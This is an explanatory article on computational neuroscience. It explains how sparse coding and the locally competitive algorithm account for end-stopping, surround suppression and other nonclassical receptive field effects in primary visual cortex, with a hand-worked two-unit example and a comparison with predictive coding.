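# How sparse coding explains nonclassical receptive field effects in visual cortex

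## Receptive fields, the effects they fail to predict, and the sparse coding model

Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons fire when an edge or bar of a particular orientation appears at a particular place in the visual field. Physiologists describe each neuron by its receptive field, a map of the light and dark pattern that drives it. The map predicts well which stimulus drives the neuron best, but it predicts much less well how the neuron responds when an experimenter lengthens that stimulus, widens it or lays a second pattern over it. The neuron may then fall almost silent, which the map does not explain.

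Sparse coding is a theory of how a population of neurons could represent an image with little total activity. In this theory, a neuron's response depends on how well other neurons already represent the same part of the image. This dependence offers a common explanation for several of the effects that the receptive field map fails to predict.

### Simple cells and how physiologists map them

Signals from the retina reach V1 through relay cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus. Retinal and geniculate cells have roughly round receptive fields, and sharp selectivity for orientation first appears in the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from cats around 1960, called a V1 neuron a simple cell if it met four conditions, which *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) lists. The receptive field had to divide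 into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light had to add up within a region and cancel between opposed regions. The map of the regions also had to predict the neuron's responses to moving or still spots of other shapes.

Physiologists now describe receptive fields in terms of ON and OFF regions. Bright light on an ON region raises the cell's response and dark lowers it, while an OFF region does the reverse. A typical simple cell has long, narrow ON and OFF regions side by side, so it responds strongly to a bar or edge parallel to those regions.

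To map a receptive field, an experimenter can flash small bright and dark spots one at a time and note which positions change the cell's firing rate. The experimenter then uses bars to find the preferred orientation and a rough length. Gratings, which are patterns of alternating light and dark bands, allow finer measurement because the experimenter can vary their orientation, spatial frequency (the spacing of the bands), phase (the position of the bands) and contrast (the difference between light and dark). In a later method, the experimenter shows random noise and averages the images that came just before each spike.

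All these methods are meant to identify the classical receptive field, which is the region and pattern of stimulation that changes a neuron's response when shown alone. A stimulus farther out may evoke no response by itself but still alter the response to something inside the field. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012) call the area where this happens the nonclassical receptive field in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*.

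### The linear-nonlinear model

The usual way to turn a map into a prediction is the linear-nonlinear model. It multiplies each pixel of the image by a weight, positive in ON regions and negative in OFF regions, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function:

r = g(w · s)

Here s is the image as a list of pixel intensities, w is the list of weights, w · s is their inner product (the weighted sum), and r is the predicted firing rate. The function g usually includes a threshold, because a firing rate cannot be negative. Some versions also square the positive values.

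Within limits, a cell's receptive field predicts its responses. According to Carandini and colleagues, the receptive field of a simple cell precisely predicts the orientation and spatial frequency of the grating that drives the cell best. They also describe an experiment by Smyth and colleagues on anaesthetised ferrets, in which a purely linear receptive field predicted one cell's responses to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73. This was the best-predicted cell in the study.

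The fixed function also narrows tuning. Priebe and Ferster (2008), in *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex*, note that neurons can have orientation tuning up to three times narrower than their maps imply. The spike threshold explains the difference, because only orientations near the best one raise the neuron's membrane potential enough to produce spikes. Narrow tuning alone is therefore not evidence against a linear-nonlinear model.

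The model is limited because the image affects the response only through a single number, the weighted sum. Two images with the same weighted sum must produce the same response, whatever g is, so adding a pattern whose weighted sum is zero should not change the response.

A pattern might evoke no spikes alone because its weighted sum is negative, and so below the threshold, yet still subtract from the response to anything shown with it. Swapping light and dark in that pattern would make the sum positive. Unless the sum were too small to cross the threshold, the reversed pattern would make the neuron fire, and a careful map would include the region it covers in the classical field. A drifting grating tests both cases as it moves, since light and dark bands pass over each point in turn.

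### Five effects that the map misses

*Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) uses the term "nonclassical receptive field effects" for both influences from the surround and nonlinear behaviour inside the classical field. This broad usage is sensible if both have the same cause.

End-stopping is a fall in firing when a bar of the preferred orientation extends beyond the classical receptive field. In recordings, the firing rate rises with the length of the bar, peaks and then drops. A linear-nonlinear model built from the map predicts that the rate will rise and then stay level, because the extra length falls where the weights are zero.

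Surround suppression is a similar effect in which a neuron's response to a patch of grating peaks at one diameter and declines at larger ones. At low contrast, the peak often occurs at a larger diameter. The linear-nonlinear model again predicts a plateau. It also cannot shift the peak, because changing the contrast multiplies the weighted sum by the same factor at every size. "Suppression" here means only the drop in firing. Sachdev and colleagues distinguish it from inhibition, the synaptic process, because a neuron can also fire less when it loses some of its excitation.

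The effect of the surround often depends on its orientation. Experimenters show this by covering the classical receptive field with a grating at the preferred orientation and placing a ring of grating around it. A ring parallel to the central grating often suppresses the response strongly, while a perpendicular ring has little effect or even increases the response. The ring alone evokes no significant response at any orientation, so the receptive field model predicts the same response as to the central grating alone, whatever the ring's orientation.

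Cross-orientation suppression occurs within the classical receptive field, without any stimulus in the surround. The experimenter superimposes a grating at right angles (the mask) on a grating of the preferred orientation (the test). The mask alone evokes little or no firing, yet the neuron responds less to the two together than to the test alone. According to Priebe and Ferster, the mask reduces the response by up to 50% when the test has high contrast and nearly eliminates it when the test has low contrast. If the neuron summed its inputs linearly, the mask's light and dark bands would cancel across each elongated region of the receptive field, and the response to the test should not change.

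In contrast-invariant orientation tuning, a plot of firing rate against orientation grows taller as contrast rises but hardly any wider. Suppose the weighted sum at orientation θ is c·f(θ), where c is the contrast, and the neuron fires when this exceeds a threshold T. It then fires at every orientation for which f(θ) is greater than T/c. Raising c lowers T/c and admits more orientations, so the curve should broaden, a prediction known as the iceberg effect. This prediction depends on the choice of g. A function that raises the sum to a power, with no threshold, would keep the width nearly constant, but Priebe and Ferster show that it would wrongly predict more firing to a high-contrast grating at the worst orientation than to a low-contrast one at the best.

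One established correction to the receptive field model is David Heeger's 1992 normalisation model, which divides each neuron's output by the activity of other neurons that cover the same part of the visual field. It describes many of the data well. Sparse coding instead starts with an objective for the whole population and derives the interactions between neurons from that objective.

### The sparse coding objective

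Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, start from the assumption that a patch of an image is approximately a sum of patterns from a fixed stock, each multiplied by some amount:

s ≈ Σᵢ aᵢΦᵢ

The dictionary is a set of patterns, called elements, each the same size as the image patch. The coefficient aᵢ is the amount of element Φᵢ in the patch. When the model is compared with V1, each element belongs to one model neuron, or unit, and its coefficient represents that unit's firing rate.

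The equation gives an image once the coefficients are known, but a visual system faces the opposite problem. It has the image and needs the coefficients. Sparse inference finds them by minimising

E(a) = ½ ‖s − Σᵢ aᵢΦᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The first term is half the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. The second term is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, multiplied by a positive constant λ. A larger λ gives the second term more weight, so the minimum shifts towards less activity and a less accurate reconstruction.

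Penalizing total activity favours a few active units over many faint ones. Take two codes with the same sum of squares. If only one unit is active, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and their absolute values add to 1. If two units are equally active, each coefficient is about 0.71 and the absolute values add to 1.41, so the penalty is 41% higher. Olshausen and Field tried the absolute value alongside two other cost functions and obtained qualitatively similar results. Zhu and Rozell use the absolute value throughout, as do Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, which gives the objective in the form above.

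Inference uses a fixed dictionary, which a separate learning process adjusts over many images. On natural scenes, learning yields elements that are localised, oriented and selective for spatial scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Olshausen and Field ended their paper by listing other response properties of simple cells that still had to be explained. Nonclassical effects are a fair test of the model because the objective used to learn the dictionary doesn't include them. Zhu and Rozell tested 72 units with well-localised elements, tuning the model's parameters once and holding them fixed across all the main simulations.

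The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input (Olshausen and Field, 1997, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*). Zhu and Rozell's is four times overcomplete. With so many elements, some must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero, and many different sets of coefficients can reconstruct the same image with the same squared error. The penalty on activity determines which set the model uses. Where several elements overlap, it favours those that describe the structure with the least activity.

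Zhu and Rozell also whiten the input, which evens out power across spatial frequencies before inference begins. Natural images have most of their power at low spatial frequencies, which correspond to broad, gradual changes in brightness, so a squared error computed on raw pixels would mostly measure how well the code captures those changes. They regard the whitening filter as a first approximation to retinal processing, and they apply it to their test bars and gratings as well. The s in the objective is therefore the filtered image.

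Finally, Zhu and Rozell require every coefficient to be zero or positive, because firing rates cannot be negative. A unit for a bright bar can then no longer represent a dark bar with a negative coefficient, so they add a copy of every element with light and dark exchanged. A coefficient of −0.4 on the original becomes +0.4 on the copy. The two members of a pair are never active together at the minimum, because lowering both coefficients equally would reduce the cost function without changing the reconstruction.

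### Element, drive and response

In discussions of receptive fields, it is easy to confuse three things associated with each unit in the model. The same confusion can arise with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that encode another network's activations as sparse features in a single pass and reconstruct those activations from a dictionary.

The dictionary element Φᵢ is a fixed pattern, the one that the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The feedforward drive is the inner product of that pattern with the image,

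bᵢ = Φᵢ · s

and it measures how well the image matches the element, with every other unit left out of account. The response aᵢ is the coefficient that inference assigns once all the units have entered the calculation.

If a dictionary has only one element, and that element has length 1, the response that minimizes E is a = b − λ when the drive b exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. This is a linear-nonlinear model with the element as its weights and λ as its threshold. The same is true of a larger dictionary if none of its elements overlap, so sparse coding differs from the linear-nonlinear model only when elements overlap.

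When elements overlap, a unit can have a strong drive but no response, because other active units already account for the part of the image that drove it. Zhu and Rozell simulate this effect, called explaining away, with the locally competitive algorithm, a recurrent network in which units with overlapping elements inhibit one another. Paiton and colleagues call the result a population nonlinearity, in contrast to the pointwise nonlinearity of a linear-nonlinear model, where a unit's response depends only on its own weighted sum. Adding a pattern orthogonal to Φᵢ does not change the drive bᵢ, but it can still change the response aᵢ by driving units whose elements overlap with Φᵢ.

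Sparse coding is thus linear only in the mapping from coefficients to image. Doubling every coefficient doubles the reconstruction, and adding two sets of coefficients adds their reconstructions. Neither property holds in general for the mapping from image to coefficients. A unit's response to two superimposed gratings need not be the sum of its responses to each, and it can be smaller than its response to one of them. The weights of a linear-nonlinear model describe how the image determines a unit's response, whereas a dictionary element describes what the unit contributes to the reconstruction.

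Olshausen and Field (1996) mapped the receptive fields of their trained units with single-pixel spots, as a physiologist might, and found them very similar in form to the dictionary elements but not identical. They attributed the main difference to sparsification, which makes each unit more selective. Zhu and Rozell also interpret the elements as classical receptive fields, based on a similar mapping simulation whose results they do not show. Similarity measured with isolated spots does not establish how a unit will respond to a long bar or a large grating, which drives many overlapping units at once.

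## How competition changes a unit's response: an example worked by hand

A two-element dictionary is enough to produce explaining away. With two units and a three-pixel image, the inference problem is small enough to solve by hand. In the example below, one unit receives the same feedforward drive from three different images, but its response falls from 0.90 to 0.44 to zero.

### The locally competitive algorithm

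Christopher Rozell and colleagues introduced the locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, in 2008. They designed the network to settle at the coefficients that minimise the sparse coding objective E. Each unit k has an internal state uₖ, which plays the part of a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aₖ, which is its coefficient. If every dictionary element has length 1 and coefficients cannot be negative, the equations are

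τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − uₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ (summing over all units n other than k)

aₖ = max(uₖ − λ, 0)

Here bₖ is the feedforward drive, Gₖₙ = Φₖ · Φₙ is the overlap between elements k and n, and the time constant τ sets how fast the internal states change. The second equation applies to the internal state the same soft threshold that a lone unit applies to its drive.

Suppose an image appears while every state is at zero. No unit is active yet, so each state rises towards its drive, and the units that match the image best reach the threshold first. Once a unit crosses the threshold, it inhibits every other unit whose element overlaps with its own, by an amount equal to the overlap times its current response. Some of these neighbours stop rising or fall back below the threshold, where they exert no inhibition. Any units they had been inhibiting then respond more strongly, and the states keep adjusting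 until the drive, the inhibition and the decay term −uₖ cancel for every unit.

The overlap between two units is the same in both directions, but the inhibition usually differs because it also depends on how active the sending unit is. A silent unit inhibits nothing, however strong its drive. Zhu and Rozell point out that two elements with a negative inner product excite each other, because the minus sign in the equation makes the term positive. The light-dark copies in their dictionary are an extreme case, with an overlap of −1. An active unit with response b − λ excites its copy by b − λ, but the copy's own drive is −b, so its state is −λ and its output is zero.

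### How to recognise the minimum

To check whether a set of coefficients minimises E, one needs only the residual, the part of the image that the reconstruction leaves out:

e = s − Σₙ aₙΦₙ

Raise one coefficient aₖ by a tiny amount ε. The error term falls by about ε(Φₖ · e), while the penalty on activity rises by ελ. If unit k is active, its coefficient can move either way, so at the minimum the gain and the cost must be equal. If it is silent, its coefficient can only go up, so the gain must not exceed the cost. This gives the optimality conditions:

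Φₖ · e = λ for every active unit

Φₖ · e ≤ λ for every silent unit

The inner product Φₖ · e is the unit's correlation with the residual. Because E is convex, every local minimum is global, so any coefficients that meet these conditions are a solution. Tang (2016), in *Convergence of LCA Flows to (C)LASSO Solutions*, derives the conditions for the problem with and without the non-negativity requirement.

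The soft threshold enforces the same conditions in the network. When the states stop changing, uₖ equals the drive minus the inhibition. Subtracting the unit's own contribution, aₖ, gives its correlation with the residual, so Φₖ · e = uₖ − aₖ. The threshold rule makes this difference equal to λ for any active unit. If the unit is silent, aₖ is zero and the difference is uₖ, which is at most λ.

The network won't necessarily reach the right answer just because that answer is a resting point. Rozell and colleagues had shown that E never rises as the network runs, but the network could still stall or wander. In *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011) offered a proof of convergence and tested the network on 256-dimensional inputs, each a noisy mixture of five elements from a dictionary of 512. In the example they plot,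 the network settled with exactly those five units active. Tang later found major gaps in the proof and supplied another, which also covers non-negative coefficients. He proved that E approaches its minimum from any starting state, and that the coefficients themselves converge if the minimum is unique.

Two later variants bring the network closer to real neurons without changing its solution. The LCA's internal state can go negative, unlike a firing rate. In *Positive Competitive Networks for Sparse Reconstruction*, Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) therefore apply the threshold to a unit's total input and let the rate itself relax towards the result. They prove that rates which start non-negative stay so, and that the resting points solve the same non-negative problem. The second variant replaces the continuous outputs with spikes. Each neuron receives a current that reflects its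 drive and its neighbours' spikes, weighted by overlap, and over time the average firing rates approach the LCA's coefficients. Du, Tian and colleagues (2024) extend this network to more realistic neuron models in *A Generalized Spiking Locally Competitive Algorithm for Multiple Optimization Problems*.

### Two units and three pixels

Take an image of three pixels in a row, where 0 means grey and 1 means bright, and ignore whitening. The dictionary has a short element and a long one:

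T = (0, 1, 0)

L = (1, 1, 1)/√3

Dividing by √3 gives L a length of 1, and the overlap between T and L is 1/√3, or about 0.58. λ is 0.1. The three images are a single bright pixel in the centre, the same pixel with one bright neighbour, and a row of three bright pixels. T has weight only on the centre pixel, which is 1 in all three images, so its drive is always 1. L's drive grows with each added pixel.

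| Image | Drive of T | Drive of L | Response of T | Response of L | Residual | T · residual | L · residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0 | (0, 0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.80 | (0.54, 0.10, −0.46) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.63 | (0.06, 0.06, 0.06) | 0.06 | 0.10 |

For the single pixel, suppose only T is active. Its response is its drive minus λ, or 0.90, which leaves 0.10 of the centre pixel unexplained. T's correlation with that residual is 0.10, which equals λ, as it must for an active unit. L's drive of 0.58 is nearly six times the threshold λ, but T already accounts for almost everything in the image that drives L. L's correlation with the residual is therefore only 0.10/√3, or about 0.06, which is below λ, so L stays silent.

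With one bright neighbour, neither unit will do alone. If only L were active, its response would be 1.05 and T's correlation with the residual would be 0.39, well above λ, so T must join in. When both are active, the two conditions are a pair of equations:

a_T + 0.577a_L = 1 − 0.1

0.577a_T + a_L = 1.155 − 0.1

Their solution is a_T = 0.44 and a_L = 0.80, which gives the reconstruction (0.46, 0.90, 0.46). This is a compromise, because L cannot brighten the left pixel without also brightening the right one, where the image is grey. Even so, both correlations equal 0.10, and no other coefficients give a lower E.

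For the full row, L alone gives a response of 1.73 − 0.10 = 1.63 and a reconstruction of 0.94 at every pixel, leaving a residual of 0.06 at each. Adding a little of T would reduce the error at a rate of 0.06 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.10, so T stays at zero. Its coefficient would be zero even if negative values were allowed, because T's correlation with the residual lies between −λ and λ.

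L's activity subtracts 0.46 from T's state for the second image and 0.94 for the third, while T's drive stays the same. This effect is called explaining away, a term from reasoning about causes, where finding one cause of an observation weakens the case for another. The term applies here because, as Balavoine and colleagues note, sparse inference can be interpreted as a search for the most probable causes of an image, given random noise and a prior expectation that most causes are absent. A bright centre pixel is good evidence for T on its own, but much weaker evidence once L's activity accounts for most of that brightness.

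T responds briefly before L silences it. If both states start at zero when the full row appears, L crosses the threshold first, but T crosses soon afterwards, before L is strong enough to prevent it. T's response peaks at about 0.32 after a little more than one time constant, then declines to zero at about 6.2 time constants. Competition between similar elements is slow. For this pair, Balavoine and colleagues' bound on the speed of convergence is one minus the overlap, or 0.42 per time constant, compared with 1 for elements with no overlap. In their drifting-grating simulations, Zhu and Rozell allow the network only 25 integration steps per frame, compared with 1,000 for a still image, so a unit may keep some response to a moving stimulus that complete inference would remove.

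### The local filter of the active units

The optimality conditions also reveal which pixels influence a response, and in which direction. Let Φ_A be the matrix whose columns are the elements of the active units, and a_A the list of their responses. Silent units contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the condition for the active ones is

Φ_Aᵀ(s − Φ_A a_A) = λ1

where 1 is a list of ones. Provided that no active element is a weighted sum of the others, rearranging gives

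a_A = (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀs − λ(Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹1

The matrix that multiplies the image, (Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀ, is the pseudo-inverse of the active part of the dictionary. Each row is the local filter of one active unit. While the same units stay active, a unit's response is the inner product of its local filter with the image, minus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the matrix changes, and the filters of the other active units can change too.

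With T alone active, the pseudo-inverse is T itself, and the filter is (0, 1, 0). With both active, the calculation gives

a_T = −0.5s₁ + s₂ − 0.5s₃ − 0.063

a_L = 0.87s₁ + 0.87s₃ − 0.063

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the pixels from left to right. T now responds through (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Its filter has negative flanks, although its dictionary element is zero there. L's filter gives no weight to the centre pixel, although its element covers all three pixels equally. For the image (1, 1, 0), the formulas return 0.44 and 0.80 as before.

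The flanks of T's filter come from T's overlap with L. The filter is T minus the part of T that lies along L, scaled up so that its inner product with T is 1. Because the filter is orthogonal to L, adding a faint copy of L to the image while both units are active raises L's response by the full amount added and leaves T's unchanged. Brightening only the left pixel, however, raises L's response by more than that pixel's share of L. This makes the reconstruction too bright in the centre, so T's response must fall.

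With the centre pixel fixed at 1, T's response depends on q, the combined brightness of the two flanking pixels. When q is below 0.07, L is silent and T's response is 0.90. Between 0.07 and 1.87, both units are active and T's response is 0.94 − 0.5q. Above 1.87, T is silent. T's response is continuous across the three ranges because units switch on and off at a response of zero. Its decline in the middle range is the model's counterpart of length tuning in real cells. Because T's filter changes between ranges, its iso-response contours bend, whereas those of a linear-nonlinear unit would be straight.

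Mapping T's receptive field by lighting one pixel at a time would show only the centre pixel, because a bright flanking pixel by itself leaves T silent. The negative flanking weights appear only when something else is making T respond and L is also active.

### What changes with contrast

Multiplying every pixel by a factor c changes the contrast of the image without changing its pattern. To find the effect on the coefficients, write them as c times some new set a′. The objective for the image cs becomes

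½‖cs − cΣₙ a′ₙΦₙ‖² + λcΣₙ a′ₙ = c²[½‖s − Σₙ a′ₙΦₙ‖² + (λ/c)Σₙ a′ₙ]

The factor c² in front does not affect where the minimum lies. Inside the brackets is the objective for the original image, with λ/c in place of λ. The scaling rule follows:

a(cs, λ) = c · a(s, λ/c)

Raising the contrast thus has the same effect on the pattern of responses as lowering the penalty on activity.

At low contrast, λ/c is large and fewer units are active. When λ/c exceeds every unit's drive for the original image, no unit is active. Just before that point, only the unit with the strongest drive is active, and which unit that is determines how contrast affects suppression. In the image (0.25, 1, 0.25), T's drive is 1 and L's is 0.87. The dim flanks reduce T's response to 76% of its response to the centre pixel alone at full contrast, and to 87% at a fifth of full contrast. Below about 0.15 of full contrast, L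 is silent and the flanks have no effect on T. In the image (1, 1, 0), L has the stronger drive, and lowering the contrast strengthens the suppression of T. T's response is 49% of its response to the centre pixel alone at full contrast and 37% at a fifth of full contrast, and T falls silent before L does.

Zhu and Rozell suggest that competitors respond less at low contrast and so suppress a unit less, which may help explain why the preferred size of a grating grows as its contrast falls. In the example, this holds only while T's drive is stronger than L's. When L matches the image better, lowering the contrast increases the relative suppression of T.

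At high contrast, λ/c approaches zero and the coefficients grow almost in proportion to the contrast. Once both units are active, T's response to (1, 1, 0) is 0.5c − 0.063, which never levels off. Firing rates in V1 do level off at high contrast, and Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that their model lacks this saturation. Some units also stay silent however high the contrast is. When all three pixels in the row are bright, L's response leaves T with a correlation of λ/√3 with the residual at any contrast. This is less than λ, so T doesn't respond.

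## End-stopping: why a longer bar can silence a cell

In the three-pixel example, a short unit falls silent when a bright row extends past the ends of its element. In the 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel found cortical neurons that behave similarly. They called one class of these end-stopped neurons hypercomplex cells, as Jiang and Rao (2021) recount in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*.

End-stopping is the easiest nonclassical effect to trace through the model, because the stimulus is stationary and only its length changes. It also has a well-developed rival explanation, in which the silenced neurons signal prediction errors.

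### Length tuning in recordings

Experimenters measure length tuning by varying the length of a bar and recording the cell's firing rate, while keeping the bar's orientation, position and width fixed. The strength of end-stopping is the drop in firing rate from the peak to the plateau at long lengths, divided by the peak. It ranges from 0, when the rate does not drop, to 1, when long bars silence the cell.

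Jürgen Bolz and Charles Gilbert published a set of such curves from cat V1 in 1986. One neuron had a receptive field of 1° by 1.75° of visual angle and responded most to a bar 1° long. Another had a field of 0.5° by 1.5° and responded most to a bar 0.5° long. In both cells, the best bar was shorter than the field's longer side. That side usually runs along the preferred orientation, so the response probably began to decline while the ends of the bar were still inside the mapped field. If so, the edge of the classical receptive field is only a rough guide to where suppression starts.

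Bolz and Gilbert also silenced layer 6, the deepest layer of the cortex, while recording from an end-stopped cell in layers 2/3, nearer the surface. With layer 6 silent, the cell responded to long bars. Its end-stopping therefore depended on other cortical neurons, although the experiment does not show what those neurons compute.

That cell was a complex cell, so it had no separate ON and OFF regions and responded to a bar of the right orientation anywhere in its field. The sparse coding model describes simple cells. For their 2013 comparison, Zhu and Rozell used an end-stopped simple cell from cat V1 that David Rose described in 1977.

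### Earlier demonstrations in sparse coding

In 2006, before Zhu and Rozell's work, Lee, Battle and colleagues reported end-stopping in a sparse coding model. Their paper, *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, was mainly about speed. Their new methods learned a dictionary of 1,024 elements for patches of 14 × 14 pixels in about two hours, while the older gradient method had produced no reasonable dictionary after 24 hours. The dictionary was about five times overcomplete, which gave each element many overlapping competitors.

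They generated bars of random orientation and length, found the bar that activated each unit most, and discarded units that no bar activated significantly. They then varied the length of each unit's best bar from one pixel to the maximum and reran inference at each length. Many coefficients fell significantly once the bar grew longer than its best length, although the paper gives no count.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues quantified the suppression in 50 randomly chosen units by comparing each unit's response to its best bar alone with its response when an aligned bar also appeared in the surround. The added bar reduced the response of 42 units, but by more than 10% in only 13 of them. Lee and colleagues claimed only qualitative agreement with recordings and described sparse coding as a possible partial explanation.

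Their inference method guesses which coefficients are positive, negative or zero, solves the remaining least-squares problem exactly, and revises the guess until the optimality conditions hold. The method has no membrane potentials, time constants or inhibitory connections, so end-stopping must come from the objective and the dictionary and does not require a neural network to carry out the inference.

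Zhu and Rozell (2010) modeled end-stopping with the locally competitive algorithm in a conference abstract, *Sparse coding models demonstrate some non-classical receptive field effects*. The abstract lists end-stopping, contrast-invariant orientation tuning and several forms of surround suppression, and cites Bolz and Gilbert for the end-stopping data. They published the full study in 2013.

### The simulation of Zhu and Rozell

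The 2013 study treats the model as a physiologist would treat an animal. Zhu and Rozell select a unit, search for the stimulus that drives it best, and then vary one property of that stimulus. These are the settings for the main experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Image patch | 16 × 16 pixels, whitened |
| Dictionary | 1,024 elements (four per pixel), doubled by light-dark copies |
| Sparsity level λ | 0.5 |
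| Time constant τ | 12 ms |
| Integration step | 1.2 ms |
| Moving stimuli | 25 steps, or 30 ms, per frame |
| Still stimuli | 1,000 steps, or 1.2 s |
| Contrast, unless varied | 0.3 |
| Units recorded | 72 |

They learned the dictionary with a standard solver for the coefficients and a λ of 0.6. The objective they state omits the factor ½ in front of the squared error, but their network uses λ itself as the threshold, so it minimises the form with the ½. The value of λ to use in that form is 0.5.

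In the end-stopping experiment, each still bar stays on for 100 time constants, compared with 2.5 for each frame of a moving stimulus. Inference therefore has time to almost finish, so the responses are close to those that minimize the objective.

Zhu and Rozell record only well-localised units. This excludes units whose elements are cut off by the border of the patch, though those units still take part in the competition. The restriction is sensible for an experiment on surrounds, but it probably favours compact units, which larger ones can most easily displace.

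For each recorded unit, Zhu and Rozell first locate the centre of the ON region by hand. They present still, circular patches of grating in every combination of size, orientation, spatial frequency and phase on a grid, and keep the one that evokes the largest response. Orientation changes in steps of 5° and diameter in steps of half a pixel. Because the search maximises the response after competition, the best grating may not be the one that most closely matches the dictionary element.

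The bar is 2 pixels wide. It has the same orientation as the best grating, and its initial length equals the grating's diameter. Zhu and Rozell shift the bar around the centre within a 5-pixel neighbourhood, keep the position with the largest response, and then vary the length from 1 to 16 pixels, the width of the patch.

The unit they plot has the same kind of curve as Rose's cell, which is good evidence that the model can produce an end-stopped unit. They report that some other model units behave this way too, but they do not say how many or compare the strength of end-stopping across units with its strength across neurons.

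### Why the response falls

At the end of each run, a unit's internal state no longer changes, and it equals the sum of three parts:

uₖ = bₖ + Eₖ − Iₖ

Here bₖ is the feedforward drive, Iₖ is the total inhibition from other active units, and Eₖ is the total excitation from active units whose overlap with element k is negative. With λ = 0.5, the unit falls silent once uₖ is 0.5 or less.

Zhu and Rozell plot these parts against bar length for the end-stopped unit. The drive grows until the bar extends beyond the element, then levels off, while the inhibition keeps growing. Recurrent excitation matters much less, and the response follows the difference between drive and inhibition.

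Because the drive levels off as the bar lengthens, the length tuning is also unlikely to be mainly an artefact of the whitening filter. The filter weakens broad, uniform regions of an image, so it could have dimmed the middle of a long bar, but then the drive would have fallen along with the response.

Zhu and Rozell also map where the inhibition comes from. At several bar lengths, they plot the position and orientation of every unit whose overlap times response exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. Most of the inhibition comes from units whose elements overlap with the recorded unit's element and lie along the same line. As the bar grows, it drives these units more strongly, so they inhibit the recorded unit more even though the overlaps stay fixed.

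The penalty on activity explains why such units take over. If we ignore whitening and the small reduction that λ causes, a single element covering a bar 8 pixels long and 1 pixel wide, with a brightness of 1, reconstructs it with a coefficient of √8, or 2.83. Two elements of half that length, placed end to end, reconstruct the bar equally well, but each needs a coefficient of 2, so the total activity is 4, or 41% more.

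If the bar is only 4 pixels long, the short element that covers it fits better, reconstructing it exactly with a coefficient of 2. At its best coefficient, 1.41, the long element leaves half of the squared intensity unexplained, because it makes the bar too dim and brightens four grey pixels next to it. Inference therefore assigns the short bar to the short unit and the long bar to the long one.

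This explanation works only if the dictionary contains a suitable long element. A short unit without a longer neighbour along its axis should keep responding to long bars. End-stopping should therefore vary from unit to unit, as it does among neurons.

In other accounts, end-stopped cells have a specific function. Dobbins, Zucker and Cynader, for example, proposed in 1987 that they help to calculate curvature. In a sparse coding model, sensitivity to curvature could be a by-product of competition between units. A unit that represents long, straight lines fits a curved line poorly, so it competes less with a short unit on the curve. The short unit could then stay active, whereas a straight line of the same length would silence it. Zhu and Rozell did not test curved lines.

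The decomposition describes a model, so its parts need not correspond one to one with synapses. The model's units inhibit each other directly, which excitatory neurons in the cortex cannot do. Those neurons might inhibit each other through inhibitory interneurons, one of several arrangements that Zhu and Rozell consider. Zhu and Rozell also note that the competition could act by division instead of subtraction. However, Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019) write in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* that such models still lack a satisfactory explanation in terms of realistic neural structures.

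### End-stopping as a prediction error

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard offered a different interpretation, called predictive coding, which Jiang and Rao review. It treats the visual cortex as a hierarchy of areas. Each area predicts the activity of the area below it and sends the prediction down through feedback connections. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends up only the difference.

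The model has two kinds of neuron at each level. Representation units hold the current estimate of what is in the image. Error units signal how far that estimate departs from the prediction. If r is the list of responses of the representation units at the first level and r̂ is the prediction from the second level, the error units signal

r − r̂

The network adjusts its estimates to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors, plus penalties on activity:

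(1/σ²)‖s − Ur‖² + (1/σₜ²)‖r − r̂‖² + penalties

The columns of U are patterns like dictionary elements, and the two variances, σ² and σₜ², set the weight of each kind of error. The first term is the reconstruction error for the image. The second has no counterpart in the sparse coding objective, which has only one level. Jiang and Rao describe sparse coding as a special case of predictive coding, with a single level and a penalty that favours coefficients near zero.

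The error units show end-stopping because the second level covers more of the image than any one part of the first. In natural scenes, a short piece of contour is usually part of a longer one, and the network learns this regularity from its training images. A long bar fits this pattern, so the second level predicts the first level's activity well and the error is small. A short bar on its own is unusual, so the prediction is less accurate and the error units respond strongly.

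Rao and Ballard tested this with three overlapping patches at the first level and one second-level module that covered them all. Of the 32 error units for the central patch, 28 lost more than half of their peak response when the bar was long. After they disabled the feedback, only five did, and those five preferred orientations slightly different from the bar's.

In predictive coding, the error units are end-stopped, while representation units for the same part of the image can remain active throughout. Jiang and Rao stress this because critics have taken persistent firing to a predictable stimulus as evidence against the theory. In sparse coding, the coefficients are end-stopped, and a short unit's silence means that a longer pattern has replaced the short one in the description of the image.

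For the bars, Rao and Ballard's predictive coding simulation used linear predictions and a quadratic penalty on activity rather than a sparse one, so every response at equilibrium was a weighted sum of pixels. Suppose that adding bright pieces to both ends of a unit's best bar cuts its response by more than half. In a linear network, the end pieces must lower the response by the same amount when shown alone. Awkwardly, dark end pieces alone would then excite the unit to more than half of its peak.

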